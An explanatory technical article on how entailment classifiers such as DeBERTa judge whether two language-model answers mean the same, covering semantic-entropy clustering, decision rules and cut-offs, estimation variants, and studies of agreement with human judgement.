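# Entailment models as judges of whether two language-model answers mean the same, and the effect of the cut-off

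## What is an entailment model, and why use one to compare answers?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Many methods for evaluating language models collect several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree, because inconsistent answers tend to be wrong more often than consistent ones. Measuring agreement requires a program that can decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Since 2023 a common choice has been an entailment model, a fairly small classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another.

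Comparing answers character by character fails because a model can word the same answer in different ways. Asked for the capital of France, it may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counting the first two as one answer gives that answer a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33, although the model is the same. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and is zero when they are all the same. Counting shared words instead can match answers with opposite meanings, since "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is not Paris" have nearly every word in common.

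### Three labels and the data behind them

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a second text follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first text is the premise, which the judge takes as true. The second is the hypothesis, which the judge tests against it. The standard is looser than in formal logic: a premise entails a hypothesis if an ordinary reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true. These examples come from the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, or MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built:

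| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" | "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." | entailment |
| "I am a lacto-vegetarian." | "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." | neutral |
| "Met my first girlfriend that way." | "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." | contradiction |

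MNLI holds about 433,000 such pairs, 392,702 of them for training. For each sentence taken from an existing text, crowd workers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect, so the three labels occur about equally often. The original sentences come from ten kinds of American English. Five of these supply the training pairs (fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides). The other five, which include face-to-face talk and the report of the 9/11 Commission, appear only in the development and test sets, so that classifiers can be tested on unfamiliar kinds of text.

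People do not always agree on the labels. For the development and test pairs, four more workers chose a label, and the majority of the five votes became the official one. All five agreed on only 58.2% of pairs. In the table above, one of the four later workers disagreed with the official label on the vegetarian pair, and another did on the girlfriend pair. An individual worker's label matched the official one 88.7% of the time, so a classifier with an accuracy of around 90% on MNLI matches the official labels about as often as a person does. The premises average 22 words, the hypotheses tend to be shorter, and none of the ten sources is a collection of short answers to factual questions, so high accuracy on MNLI does not establish how well a classifier compares two one-line answers from a language model.

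### From two texts to three probabilities

The usual classifier is a DeBERTa model, which builds on the BERT network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developers hide some of the words in a large body of ordinary text (15% of the word pieces, in BERT's case) and train the network to predict them from the words on both sides, which requires no human labels. In fine-tuning, they add one small output layer and continue training all the weights on labelled examples, here the pairs of MNLI. Pre-training takes far more computation. For the large DeBERTa model, He, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *DeBERTa* that pre-training took 20 days on 96 graphics processors, while each fine-tuning run took an hour or two on one machine.

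DeBERTa differs from BERT mainly in how it handles word order. BERT adds a word's content and position into a single vector. DeBERTa keeps them in separate vectors and computes how much one word influences another from their contents and the distance between them. For instance, "deep" and "learning" influence each other more when they are side by side than when they are in separate sentences. The change improved accuracy on MNLI modestly, to 91.1%, compared with 90.2% for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on about twice as much text.

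To score a pair, the classifier takes both texts as one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between premise and hypothesis. In every layer, attention updates the vector of each word using the words of both texts, so "Rome" in the hypothesis can bear directly on "Paris" in the premise. A method that boils each text down to a vector of its own and compares the two vectors afterwards has no such step. After the last layer, the vector at the front marker, *h*, stands for the pair as a whole. The output layer turns it into one raw score *z* for each label:

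z = W h + b

Here W is a matrix with a row for each of the three labels, and b is a list of three constants. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(entailment) = exp(z_ent) / [exp(z_ent) + exp(z_neu) + exp(z_con)]

For example, raw scores of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The pair's entailment score is the first probability, 0.867. These scores come from a single vector, taken at the front marker, that represents the whole pair of texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the front marker as a bottleneck that discards useful information from the other words and from earlier layers.

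Two studies that both report a DeBERTa judge may have used different classifiers, with different weights and training data. Many papers use Microsoft's deberta-large-mnli, which Microsoft lists as 91.3% accurate on the familiar kinds of text and 91.1% on the unfamiliar ones. It has 24 layers and, judging by He and colleagues' figures for the size of its position component, a little over 400 million parameters. (The 1.5 billion that Kuhn and colleagues report matches a separate version with 48 layers.) Another classifier, available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is based on the later DeBERTa-v3 and was trained on both MNLI and SNLI, an older set of pairs about image captions.

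### Why both directions

One sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. The Hugging Face page gives the pair "A man is eating pizza" and "A man eats something". The first entails the second, but the second does not entail the first, because he could be eating soup. Sameness of meaning must hold in both directions, so a test that checked entailment in only one would treat any vague answer as the same as every precise answer that implies it.

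The remedy is to test for entailment in both directions. If A entails B and B entails A, neither text contains information that the other lacks. Kuhn and colleagues use this as their working definition of equal meaning. They trace the idea in linguistics back to a 1968 article by Peter Culicover, and in language processing to a 2009 paper in which Sebastian Padó and colleagues measured the quality of machine translation as semantic equivalence.

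What an evaluator wants from such a test is an equivalence relation, a relation with these properties:

- Reflexive: every answer means the same as itself.
- Symmetric: if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A.
- Transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

An equivalence relation sorts any set of answers into groups so that each answer belongs to exactly one group. Such groups are needed for a definite count of how many different things the model said. Under strict logical entailment, two-way entailment is an equivalence relation. Every statement entails itself, and swapping A and B doesn't change whether each entails the other. If A and B entail each other, and B and C do too, then A entails C because A entails B and B entails C. C entails A for the same reason.

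Entailment in NLI is weaker than that, so the argument no longer strictly holds. A may make B very probable, and B may make C very probable, while A still leaves C in some doubt. A trained classifier also makes mistakes. Of the three properties, only symmetry can be relied on in practice, because the test checks both directions.

An answer's meaning may also depend on the question. "Paris" on its own is not a statement, so it cannot entail that Paris is the capital of France. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer before comparing them, and the one-word answer and the full sentence then entail each other.

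Mutual entailment can also be stricter than the question requires. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to say when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer gave 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the test counted them as different answers, and the method wrongly flagged the model's answer as unreliable. The test correctly applied its definition, which requires two answers to carry the same information, but evaluators often care only whether the answers are compatible.

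### Uses, and the score that most studies report

The best-known use is to detect unreliable answers from disagreement among samples. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers to each trivia question from the TriviaQA dataset and found an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model had answered correctly and 3.89 when it had not. Their main measure, semantic entropy, refines this count by weighting each meaning by its probability. This approach cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

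An equivalence judge can also test whether a model's answers stay consistent when the evaluator rephrases the prompt instead of repeating it. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, VL-Uncertainty, which alters both the image and the text of a question and then groups the answers by meaning. Another use is to grade an answer against a reference, so that "It's Paris" is marked correct when the answer key has "Paris".

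Most of the evidence on these judges comes from the first use, and it comes as a single statistic, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Say a method scores five answers. The two wrong ones get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right ones get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. (The definition in the paper by Kuhn and colleagues has "correct" and "incorrect" the wrong way round.)

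Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of task and model. Entropy computed from the probabilities of the exact wordings, which treats paraphrases as different answers, averaged 0.691. This gap of about 0.1 is the main practical argument for comparing meanings.

But AUROC is limited evidence about the judge. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot be used to choose a cut-off. It also measures the whole process from sampling to final score, so a judge that often splits paraphrases apart might do little harm to the AUROC if it does so equally often for right and wrong answers. A high AUROC can also come from something other than comparing meanings. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) examines when a small language model should hand a question to a larger one.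 On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a simplified semantic entropy picked out the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871, well ahead of a score based on each problem's difficulty. It also did well on a synthetic arithmetic test, but there a rule that considered only how hard the question appeared matched it almost exactly, so comparing meanings had added nothing.

### Why a small classifier, and why still

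In 2023, entailment models appealed largely because they were fast to run. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 runs of the judge. With DeBERTa, these runs added little time. Kuhn and colleagues, whose largest language model had 30 billion parameters, describe comparing one pair as much faster than generating a single token (a word or piece of a word) with the main model. The classifier also needs no prompt, so its results don't depend on how instructions are worded. It does not sample, so the same pair gets the same scores on every run, and anyone can download the weights and repeat the calculation.

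Language models have improved enormously since then, but the classifier is still in use. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, apply deberta-large-mnli in both directions to group answers from models as recent as Gemma 4. To grade those answers against references, they use a prompted language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Pishehvar and colleagues use the same DeBERTa classifier and treat a pair as equivalent when the entailment score exceeds 0.5 in both directions. A survey of the field, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), calls semantic entropy with mutual entailment the foundational work and describes prompted models as the more flexible judge. Researchers who want to replace the classifier still compare their methods with it. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, instead group answers by the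 distance between their vectors, and they argue that this loses little accuracy and makes the groups easier to inspect.

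## How do entailment scores become a verdict of same meaning?

An entailment model gives probabilities for one premise and one hypothesis. To count the different meanings in ten of a language model's answers, an evaluator also needs a rule that turns the probabilities for each pair of answers into a yes or no, and a procedure that uses those verdicts to group the answers. Most studies start from the procedure that Kuhn and colleagues published in 2023, but they often change the rule, and two reasonable rules can give different verdicts on the same pair.

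### Sorting answers into clusters

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" four times, with "Paris", "It's Paris", "Rome" and "The capital of France is Paris". The first answer opens the first meaning cluster, a group of answers that the judge treats as saying the same thing. The program then takes the other answers in turn:

1. It puts the question in front of the new answer and in front of the first member of an existing cluster.
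2. It runs the classifier on the two texts twice, once with the older answer as the premise and once with the new one as the premise.
3. If entailment is the most probable label both times, it adds the new answer to that cluster and moves on to the next answer.
4. If not, it tries the next cluster. An answer that matches no cluster opens a new one.

If the classifier makes no mistakes, "It's Paris" joins "Paris", "Rome" opens a second cluster, and the full sentence joins the first. The program compares the full sentence only with "Paris", never with "It's Paris". In pseudocode:

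```
clusters = [[first answer]]
for each later answer a:
    for each cluster c in clusters:
        b = first member of c
        forward  = label(premise = question + b, hypothesis = question + a)
        backward = label(premise = question + a, hypothesis = question + b)
        if forward is entailment and backward is entailment:
            add a to c
            stop looking
    if a joined no cluster:
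        add [a] to clusters
```

Kuhn and colleagues' pseudocode has no instruction to stop after a match. Taken literally, it would add a matching answer to its cluster and then also open a new cluster for it. Their prose and the comments in the pseudocode make the intention clear, so those are the better guide for reimplementing the method.

Comparing a new answer with only one member of each cluster greatly reduces the number of comparisons. The shortcut relies on transitivity, which a trained classifier doesn't guarantee, so the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

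Sorting M answers takes M(M − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons if every answer has a different meaning, which is the worst case, and M − 1 if they all match. If the answers form K clusters, comparing the first answers in each cluster with one another takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, and each of the other M − K answers needs at most K. Ten answers in two clusters therefore take at most 1 + 8 × 2 = 17 comparisons, or 34 runs of the classifier, compared with 45 comparisons and 90 runs if all ten differ in meaning.

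Some later methods make more comparisons. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that answer questions about images, compares every pair of answers, links those that match, and treats each connected set as a cluster. The order of the answers then makes no difference, but two answers that the judge found different can share a cluster if both match a third. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) still compares each answer with one representative per cluster, but uses the cluster's most probable member. It takes the answers from most to least probable and adds each to the cluster that matches best, rather than the first that matches.

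### From clusters to semantic entropy

Once the answers are in clusters, the evaluator can measure how far the model's probability is spread over different meanings. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of these. The probability of a meaning *c* is the sum over all the answers that express it:

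p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

Semantic entropy is the entropy of this distribution over meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the meanings c

The figures of 0.94 and 0.33 for the Paris example come from this formula. With "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1 as separate answers, the entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 = 0.94

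With "Paris" and "It's Paris" in one cluster, it is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33

Kuhn and colleagues compare this with a case that has the same three probabilities but "Rome" as the second answer. All three meanings now differ, so the semantic entropy should stay at 0.94. A false merge, in which the judge wrongly treats "Paris" and "Rome" as the same, would lower the entropy to 0.33, as if the model were nearly sure of its answer. The opposite error, a false split, would leave "Paris" and "It's Paris" in separate clusters in the first case and keep the entropy at 0.94.

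The effect of a wrong verdict on the entropy depends on how probable the two answers are. Merging "Rome" with "London" would lower the entropy only from 0.94 to 0.69, because the two answers together have just half of the probability. Two judges with the same percentage of correct verdicts can therefore produce quite different entropies.

Weighting the meanings by probability improves on counting them, by an amount that depends on the task. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.79 from the number of clusters alone and 0.83 from semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage, the figures were 0.66 and 0.77.

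#### Estimating it from a sample

The definition covers every answer that the model could give, but an evaluator has only a sample. Studies have handled this in different ways, and the differences affect the numbers quite a bit. The 2023 paper estimates semantic entropy by averaging over the clusters in the sample:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/K) Σ ln p(C_i | x), summed over the K clusters

Kuhn and colleagues call this an unbiased estimate of the entropy, which seems to be a mistake. The definition of entropy requires common meanings to count more than rare ones, as they would in an average over the sampled answers. This formula averages over clusters, which gives every meaning equal weight. For the clusters above, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. For two clusters with 0.5 each it gives 0.69, so it ranks the nearly certain model as more uncertain than the evenly divided one.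 The measure predicted errors well in their experiments, but its values differ from the entropies in the worked example.

Farquhar and colleagues weight each term by the probability of its cluster, as in the definition. They also divide the cluster probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1, which is necessary because they adjust for the length of the answers. A sentence of ten tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so longer sentences look improbable merely because they are long. Length normalisation replaces the product with the geometric mean, here 0.8. Two such sentences in one cluster then add up to 1.6, which is too large to be a probability. However, rescaling treats the sampled answers as if they were every answer the model could generate, even when they account for only a small part of the total probability.

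Both kinds of estimate are still used. LM-Polygraph, a software library of uncertainty measures for language models, includes a "mean" version from the 2023 paper and a "direct" version from later work, according to its *lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy module*. Researchers who report semantic entropy should state which version they used.

The frequency-based version avoids token probabilities altogether. Farquhar and colleagues call it discrete semantic entropy and replace the probability of a cluster with its share of the sampled answers:

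p(C_i | x) ≈ n_i / M

Here n_i is the number of answers in the cluster. If nine of ten answers say Paris and one says London, the result is again 0.33. With eight and two it is 0.50. They needed this version for GPT-4 because users could not get its token probabilities at the time. They found that this version performed about as well as the standard one. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses the name "cluster-assignment entropy" for the same quantity.

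The frequency-based version of the entropy has a maximum of ln M, where M is the number of sampled answers. It reaches this maximum when every answer lands in its own cluster, which gives 1.61 for five answers, 2.30 for ten and 3.00 for twenty. An evaluator who changes the number of samples therefore has to adjust the cut-off for "too uncertain".

### Rules for a single pair

All of this depends on the verdict about each pair, and several rules can turn the same probabilities into a verdict. The table below applies six rules to two invented pairs of answers. The three numbers are the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order.

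| Rule for "same meaning" | First pair: 0.45 / 0.40 / 0.15 in both directions | Second pair: 0.95 / 0.04 / 0.01 one way, 0.45 / 0.50 / 0.05 the other |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment is the most probable label in both directions | same | different |
| Entailment score is at least 0.5 in both directions | different | different |
| Entailment in one direction; the other may be neutral | same | same |
| Entailment in the first direction only | same | same |
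| Average of the two entailment scores is at least 0.5 | different (0.45) | same (0.70) |
| Neutral dropped and the rest rescaled; at least 0.5 in both directions | same (0.75 both ways) | same (0.99 and 0.90) |

The first rule, from the original procedure, accepts entailment when it is the most probable of the classifier's three labels. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) applies this rule to a language model's explanations of whether one variable causes another, and uses the resulting entropy to decide how much weight to give the model's answer. The rule needs no cut-off, but the most probable of three labels can have a probability only slightly above one third, so the rule can accept entailment when its probability is below one half.

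A cut-off of 0.5 excludes those cases. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combines semantic entropy with other signals to detect false answers, and puts two answers in the same cluster if the entailment score is at least 0.5 in both directions. Any label with more than half of the probability is also the most probable label, so this rule is at least as strict as the original for any pair. The two rules disagree only when entailment is the most probable label but scores below 0.5, as it does for the first pair in the table.

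#### Dropping the neutral label

Some classifiers have no neutral output. In *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*, the developer potsawee describes one that was trained on all three labels. Its neutral output was then removed, leaving only probabilities for entailment and contradiction. For the first pair, the entailment score becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, so the pair that failed at a cut-off of 0.5 now passes on the same evidence.

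Dropping the neutral label can cause serious errors in a test for sameness of meaning, because a cut-off of 0.5 then requires only that entailment be more probable than contradiction. If a classifier assigns 0.04 to entailment, 0.95 to neutral and 0.01 to contradiction, removing neutral and rescaling the other two raises the entailment score to 0.80, although the original probability that the second text did *not* follow from the first was 0.96. Neutral is often the correct label when one answer adds a detail that the other lacks, so removing it takes away much of the reason for checking both directions. A two-label classifier makes more sense when the evaluator only wants to find contradictions.

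The credal method takes a superficially similar step, with a prompted language model as its judge. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and the cut-off is one half. But the discarded probability belongs to words that don't answer the prompt, rather than to a third verdict.

#### Allowing one neutral direction

Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule when they tested GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. DeBERTa then compared these short answers with one another and with the original claim. DeBERTa missed somewhat more true entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did, so they used what they call a "non-defeating" check, which accepts a pair if at least one answer entails the other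 and neither contradicts the other.

It would also put the answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" about BSkyB's digital service in one cluster, since the year neither entails nor contradicts the full date. But a vague answer can then bring precise answers that disagree into the same cluster. If "1998" is the first member of a cluster, "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" can both join it, because each entails the year and the program never compares the two dates.

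#### One direction, or an average

*RAmbla* (Bolton, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2024), a set of reliability tests for language models in biomedicine, lists several ways to compare an answer with a reference text. One is to run the classifier in a single direction. If the reference is the premise, an answer that leaves out half of the information can pass. If the answer is the premise, it can pass with extra claims that the reference doesn't support. The result also depends on the order of the inputs, which is easy to get backwards because descriptions of it differ. The usual convention is to test whether the second text follows from the first, but potsawee describes the classifier as testing whether the first is supported by the second.

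Bolton and colleagues list three ways to combine the results from the two directions: a strict rule that requires entailment in both, a relaxed rule that accepts entailment in one and neutral in the other, and an average of the two entailment scores. They give results for the two rules but not for the average. Averaging produces a number instead of a verdict, so it needs its own cut-off, and they don't propose one.

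Averaging the two scores lets a high score in one direction make up for a low score in the other. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.95 and 0.45 fail if both must exceed it, but their average of 0.70 passes. Even scores of 0.99 and 0.02 would pass, since they average 0.505. One would expect roughly this pattern from "A man is eating pizza" and "A man eats something", which two-way entailment is supposed to treat as different in meaning. To guarantee that both scores are at least 0.5, an evaluator would have to require an average of at least 0.75, which would reject some pairs that the two-way rule accepts, such as 0.6 and 0.6.

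### Which model is doing the judging

Some of the best-known results in this field come from using GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of an entailment classifier. Farquhar and colleagues did this in their main experiments, on sentence-length answers. They gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers, and asked it to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy therefore supports grouping answers by two-way entailment, but it doesn't measure DeBERTa's performance. The researchers used DeBERTa for the biographies, where it gave a higher AUROC on their training data than the alternatives.

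If a judge replies with a single word and its token probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator has no score to which a cut-off can be applied. The wording of the prompt then partly determines how strict the judge is, as a threshold would. The prompt in *VISTA* for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, includes the instruction "Ignore differences in wording or detail level". The model could well judge a full date and the year alone to be the same answer, even though the program still requires a "yes" in both directions.

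Among the classifiers, Microsoft's deberta-large-mnli is the usual choice. Bolton and colleagues use it, and so do the semantic-entropy baselines in the credal paper. It is also the default in LM-Polygraph, as LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.deberta* shows, so a user who specifies nothing gets this model. Other studies have chosen differently:

- Bera and colleagues use a DeBERTa-v3-base model, a smaller network from a later generation.
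- *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses tasksource/deberta-base-long-nli with the original clustering procedure, and leaves users free to substitute another classifier.
- *SENECA* (2026), which deals with estimating entropy from small samples, uses a fine-tuned DeBERTaV3. It puts the prompt in front of each answer and specifies "strict entailment", meaning entailment in both directions.

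Specifying "strict" is useful because the 2024 paper contains both a strict and a relaxed rule, so citing it doesn't show which one a later study applied. Citing the original software doesn't show this either, because the code that Kuhn and colleagues released in 2023 is deprecated and a newer repository for the 2024 experiments has replaced it.

The 2024 paper repeats the figure of 1.5 billion parameters for DeBERTa-large, which is almost certainly too high. PromptLayer's *deberta xlarge mnli* gives only 750 million for the next size up, and the figures in Microsoft's *DeBERTaV3* add up to about 435 million for the later v3 large model. The mistake could lead someone reproducing the work to look for a checkpoint with 1.5 billion parameters.

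Swapping one checkpoint for another can cause errors, because the three outputs do not always come in the same order. The configuration of Microsoft's DeBERTa, quoted in the Hugging Face forum thread *Small Doubt*, lists contradiction, neutral and entailment. The classifier in Hugging Face's *nli deberta v3 large* lists contradiction, entailment and neutral. A program written for the first model takes the third number as the entailment score. If its user switches to the second model and changes nothing else, the program will read the neutral score instead, and it will merge unrelated answers and separate true paraphrases without showing an error message. It's therefore worth running a few obvious paraphrases through any new judge before trusting its clusters.

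## How often do the verdicts match human judgement?

On short, coherent answers to factual questions, people have agreed with roughly 85% to 95% of entailment models' verdicts. This range comes from the few studies that have checked the verdicts directly, most of which labelled only a few hundred items. Some studies counted single verdicts, some counted whole groupings, and some counted only the pairs that the judge had merged, so a judge that scores 94% in one study may be worse than one that scores 89% in another.

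### Short factual answers

Kuhn and colleagues ran the first check when they introduced the method in 2023. They took 300 samples from each of TriviaQA and CoQA and labelled by hand whether the answers meant the same. The answers came from a 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an openly available language model from 2022. DeBERTa's verdicts matched the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. For CoQA, the main text gives 95.5% and the appendix 95.3%. The appendix is probably right, because 286 correct verdicts out of 300 is 95.3%, and no whole number out of 300 gives 95.5%.

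The classifier made 22 mistakes on TriviaQA and 14 on CoQA. The 95% confidence intervals for its accuracy are about 89% to 95% on TriviaQA and about 92% to 97% on CoQA, so the apparent advantage on CoQA could be due to chance.

Both figures come from answers that made sense. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words, and Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many of the answers to CoQA questions were nonsensical combinations of words from the supplied passage. The researchers labelled 100 verdicts at this setting and found only 61% of them correct. People would presumably struggle to agree on what such answers mean, so the 61% figure has little bearing on verdicts about ordinary answers. It is still a good reason to read some of the samples before trusting the clusters.

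*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent audit, with a newer language model and a larger classifier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, ten times each, and DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge clustered the answers. Claude 4.5 then judged whether each cluster contained only equivalent answers and whether different clusters had different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its labels. They put the clustering accuracy at 94%. Most of the errors were wordy refusals placed in separate clusters, even though they all conveyed the same lack of information.

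Two features of this design may have raised the figure. The reviewers started from Claude's labels instead of making their own, which makes it easy to let a doubtful label stand. The clustering procedure also first converts numbers and dates to a standard form, which removes some comparisons that the classifier tends to get wrong.

It is also unclear what the 94% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of questions, the standard is strict, since one misplaced answer makes the whole question count as wrong. Suppose the classifier separated one answer from nine others that meant the same in six of the 100 questions. Each mistake would affect 9 of that question's 45 pairs, or 54 of the audit's 4,500 pairs in total. The same clusters would score 94% by question and 98.8% by pair.

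Simple word matching can also do well on answers this short. Kuhn and colleagues graded answers with a rule that accepts an answer if its word overlap with a reference, measured by Rouge-L, exceeds 0.3. The rule agreed with their own grading of 200 answers 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. Matching a fixed reference is a different task from comparing two samples, but the result suggests that many TriviaQA answers are easy to compare by any method, so a high score there is not very hard to achieve.

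Lamb and colleagues also tried using two-way entailment to grade Llama's answers to TriviaQA. Its grades matched those from their string-matching rules for 91% of the answers. This comparison is between two programs, so it doesn't show which one was right about the other 9%.

### Whole groupings, and prompted models as judges

Semantic entropy depends on the finished clusters, and an early wrong verdict can affect which clusters later answers join. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) therefore compared finished clusters with a person's grouping of the same answers in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They used 131 questions with several correct answers each, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one annotator sorted all 13,100 answers by meaning.

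They scored the match with three measures. Suppose, for example, that a person sorts six answers into a group of four and a group of two. The judge forms the same groups, except that it leaves one of the four on its own. Of the 15 possible pairs of answers, the person puts 7 together, and the judge puts together 4 of those 7 and no others.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and the person make the same decision, either to group the two answers or to keep them apart. Here they agree on 12 of 15 pairs, which gives 0.80.

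The Fowlkes–Mallows index ignores pairs that both keep apart. It divides the number of pairs that both put together by the geometric mean of the numbers that each puts together:

FMI = 4 / √(4 × 7) = 0.76

Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. Mutual information, *I*, is the drop in uncertainty about the person's group for an answer once the judge's group is known. The usual version divides it by the average entropy of the two groupings:

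NMI = 2I / (E_person + E_judge)

In the example, the judge never mixes answers from the person's two groups, so an answer's group under the judge determines its group under the person. *I* therefore equals the entropy of the person's grouping, 0.637. The judge's grouping has an entropy of 1.011, so the score is 2 × 0.637 / (0.637 + 1.011) = 0.77.

The measures differ much more when the judge does something extreme:

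| Judge's grouping (the person has groups of 4 and 2) | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four on its own | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| All six together | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0 |
| All six apart | 0.53 | 0 | 0.52 |

The Fowlkes–Mallows index is lenient towards a judge that merges everything, and normalised mutual information is lenient towards one that splits everything.

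McCabe and colleagues tested a small DeBERTa-v3 classifier with and without the question in front of each answer. They also tested GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge, using the prompt that Farquhar and colleagues had written for GPT-3.5. For a third approach, they turned each answer into a vector with an embedding model and grouped vectors that lay close together. They reported results separately for questions where the annotator had found only one meaning and for questions with several.

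On these two sets of questions, DeBERTa without the question had pairwise agreement of 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini, which did better on mutual information. By most measures, a judge that tested entailment in both directions matched the annotator best, ahead of methods that grouped vectors. McCabe and colleagues considered DeBERTa without the question and GPT-4o-mini roughly equal, and used DeBERTa for the rest of their work because it cost less.

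The measures may conflict partly because of questions whose answers all have the same meaning. If the person puts all 100 answers in one group, mutual information is zero however the judge groups them. By the usual convention, the normalised score is then 1 if the judge also forms a single group and 0 otherwise. A judge that puts one of the 100 answers in a separate group would have pairwise agreement of 0.98 but normalised mutual information of 0. GPT-4o-mini could therefore score higher on normalised mutual information by getting more questions completely right, even if it made larger errors on the rest.

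DeBERTa looks better in these results than in the earlier comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, where it missed somewhat more true entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The two studies used different classifiers and different kinds of answers, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The newer study also had GPT-4o-mini judge its own answers.

With only one annotator, we can't tell how often a second person would have agreed. Individual workers matched the official MNLI labels about as often as DeBERTa matched this annotator, so agreement of 0.85 to 0.89 might be near the highest score any judge could reach, or well below it. The scores depend heavily on the annotator's rule for extra detail, such as whether a full date and the year alone count as the same answer. They are also less precise than one would expect from almost 650,000 pairs, because the pairs come from 131 questions and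 errors on the same question tend to occur together.

An agreement figure applies only to the judge tested. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use a prompted model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, to group 16 answers to each question. In their main experiments the same model also writes the answers. One of their confidence measures is the share of answers that the judge considers equivalent to a given one, so every false split lowers it. They cite Lamb and colleagues, but the 94% in that paper describes clusters from DeBERTa and is not evidence about Qwen. Matta and colleagues also discard refusals, which caused most of the errors in the DeBERTa audit.

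Matta and colleagues repeated their tests on nine other models with the same judge. They argue that this guards against judge bias, but it can't expose a mistake that the judge makes on every model's answers. Finding such a mistake would take a second judge or human labels.

### What a single percentage can hide

Some audits cover only pairs that the judge has merged. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) applied a small entailment model to answers from eight language models on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. In an audit of 200 merges, 16 were clearly wrong (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%). The true share of false merges may be higher, since this count excludes borderline cases.

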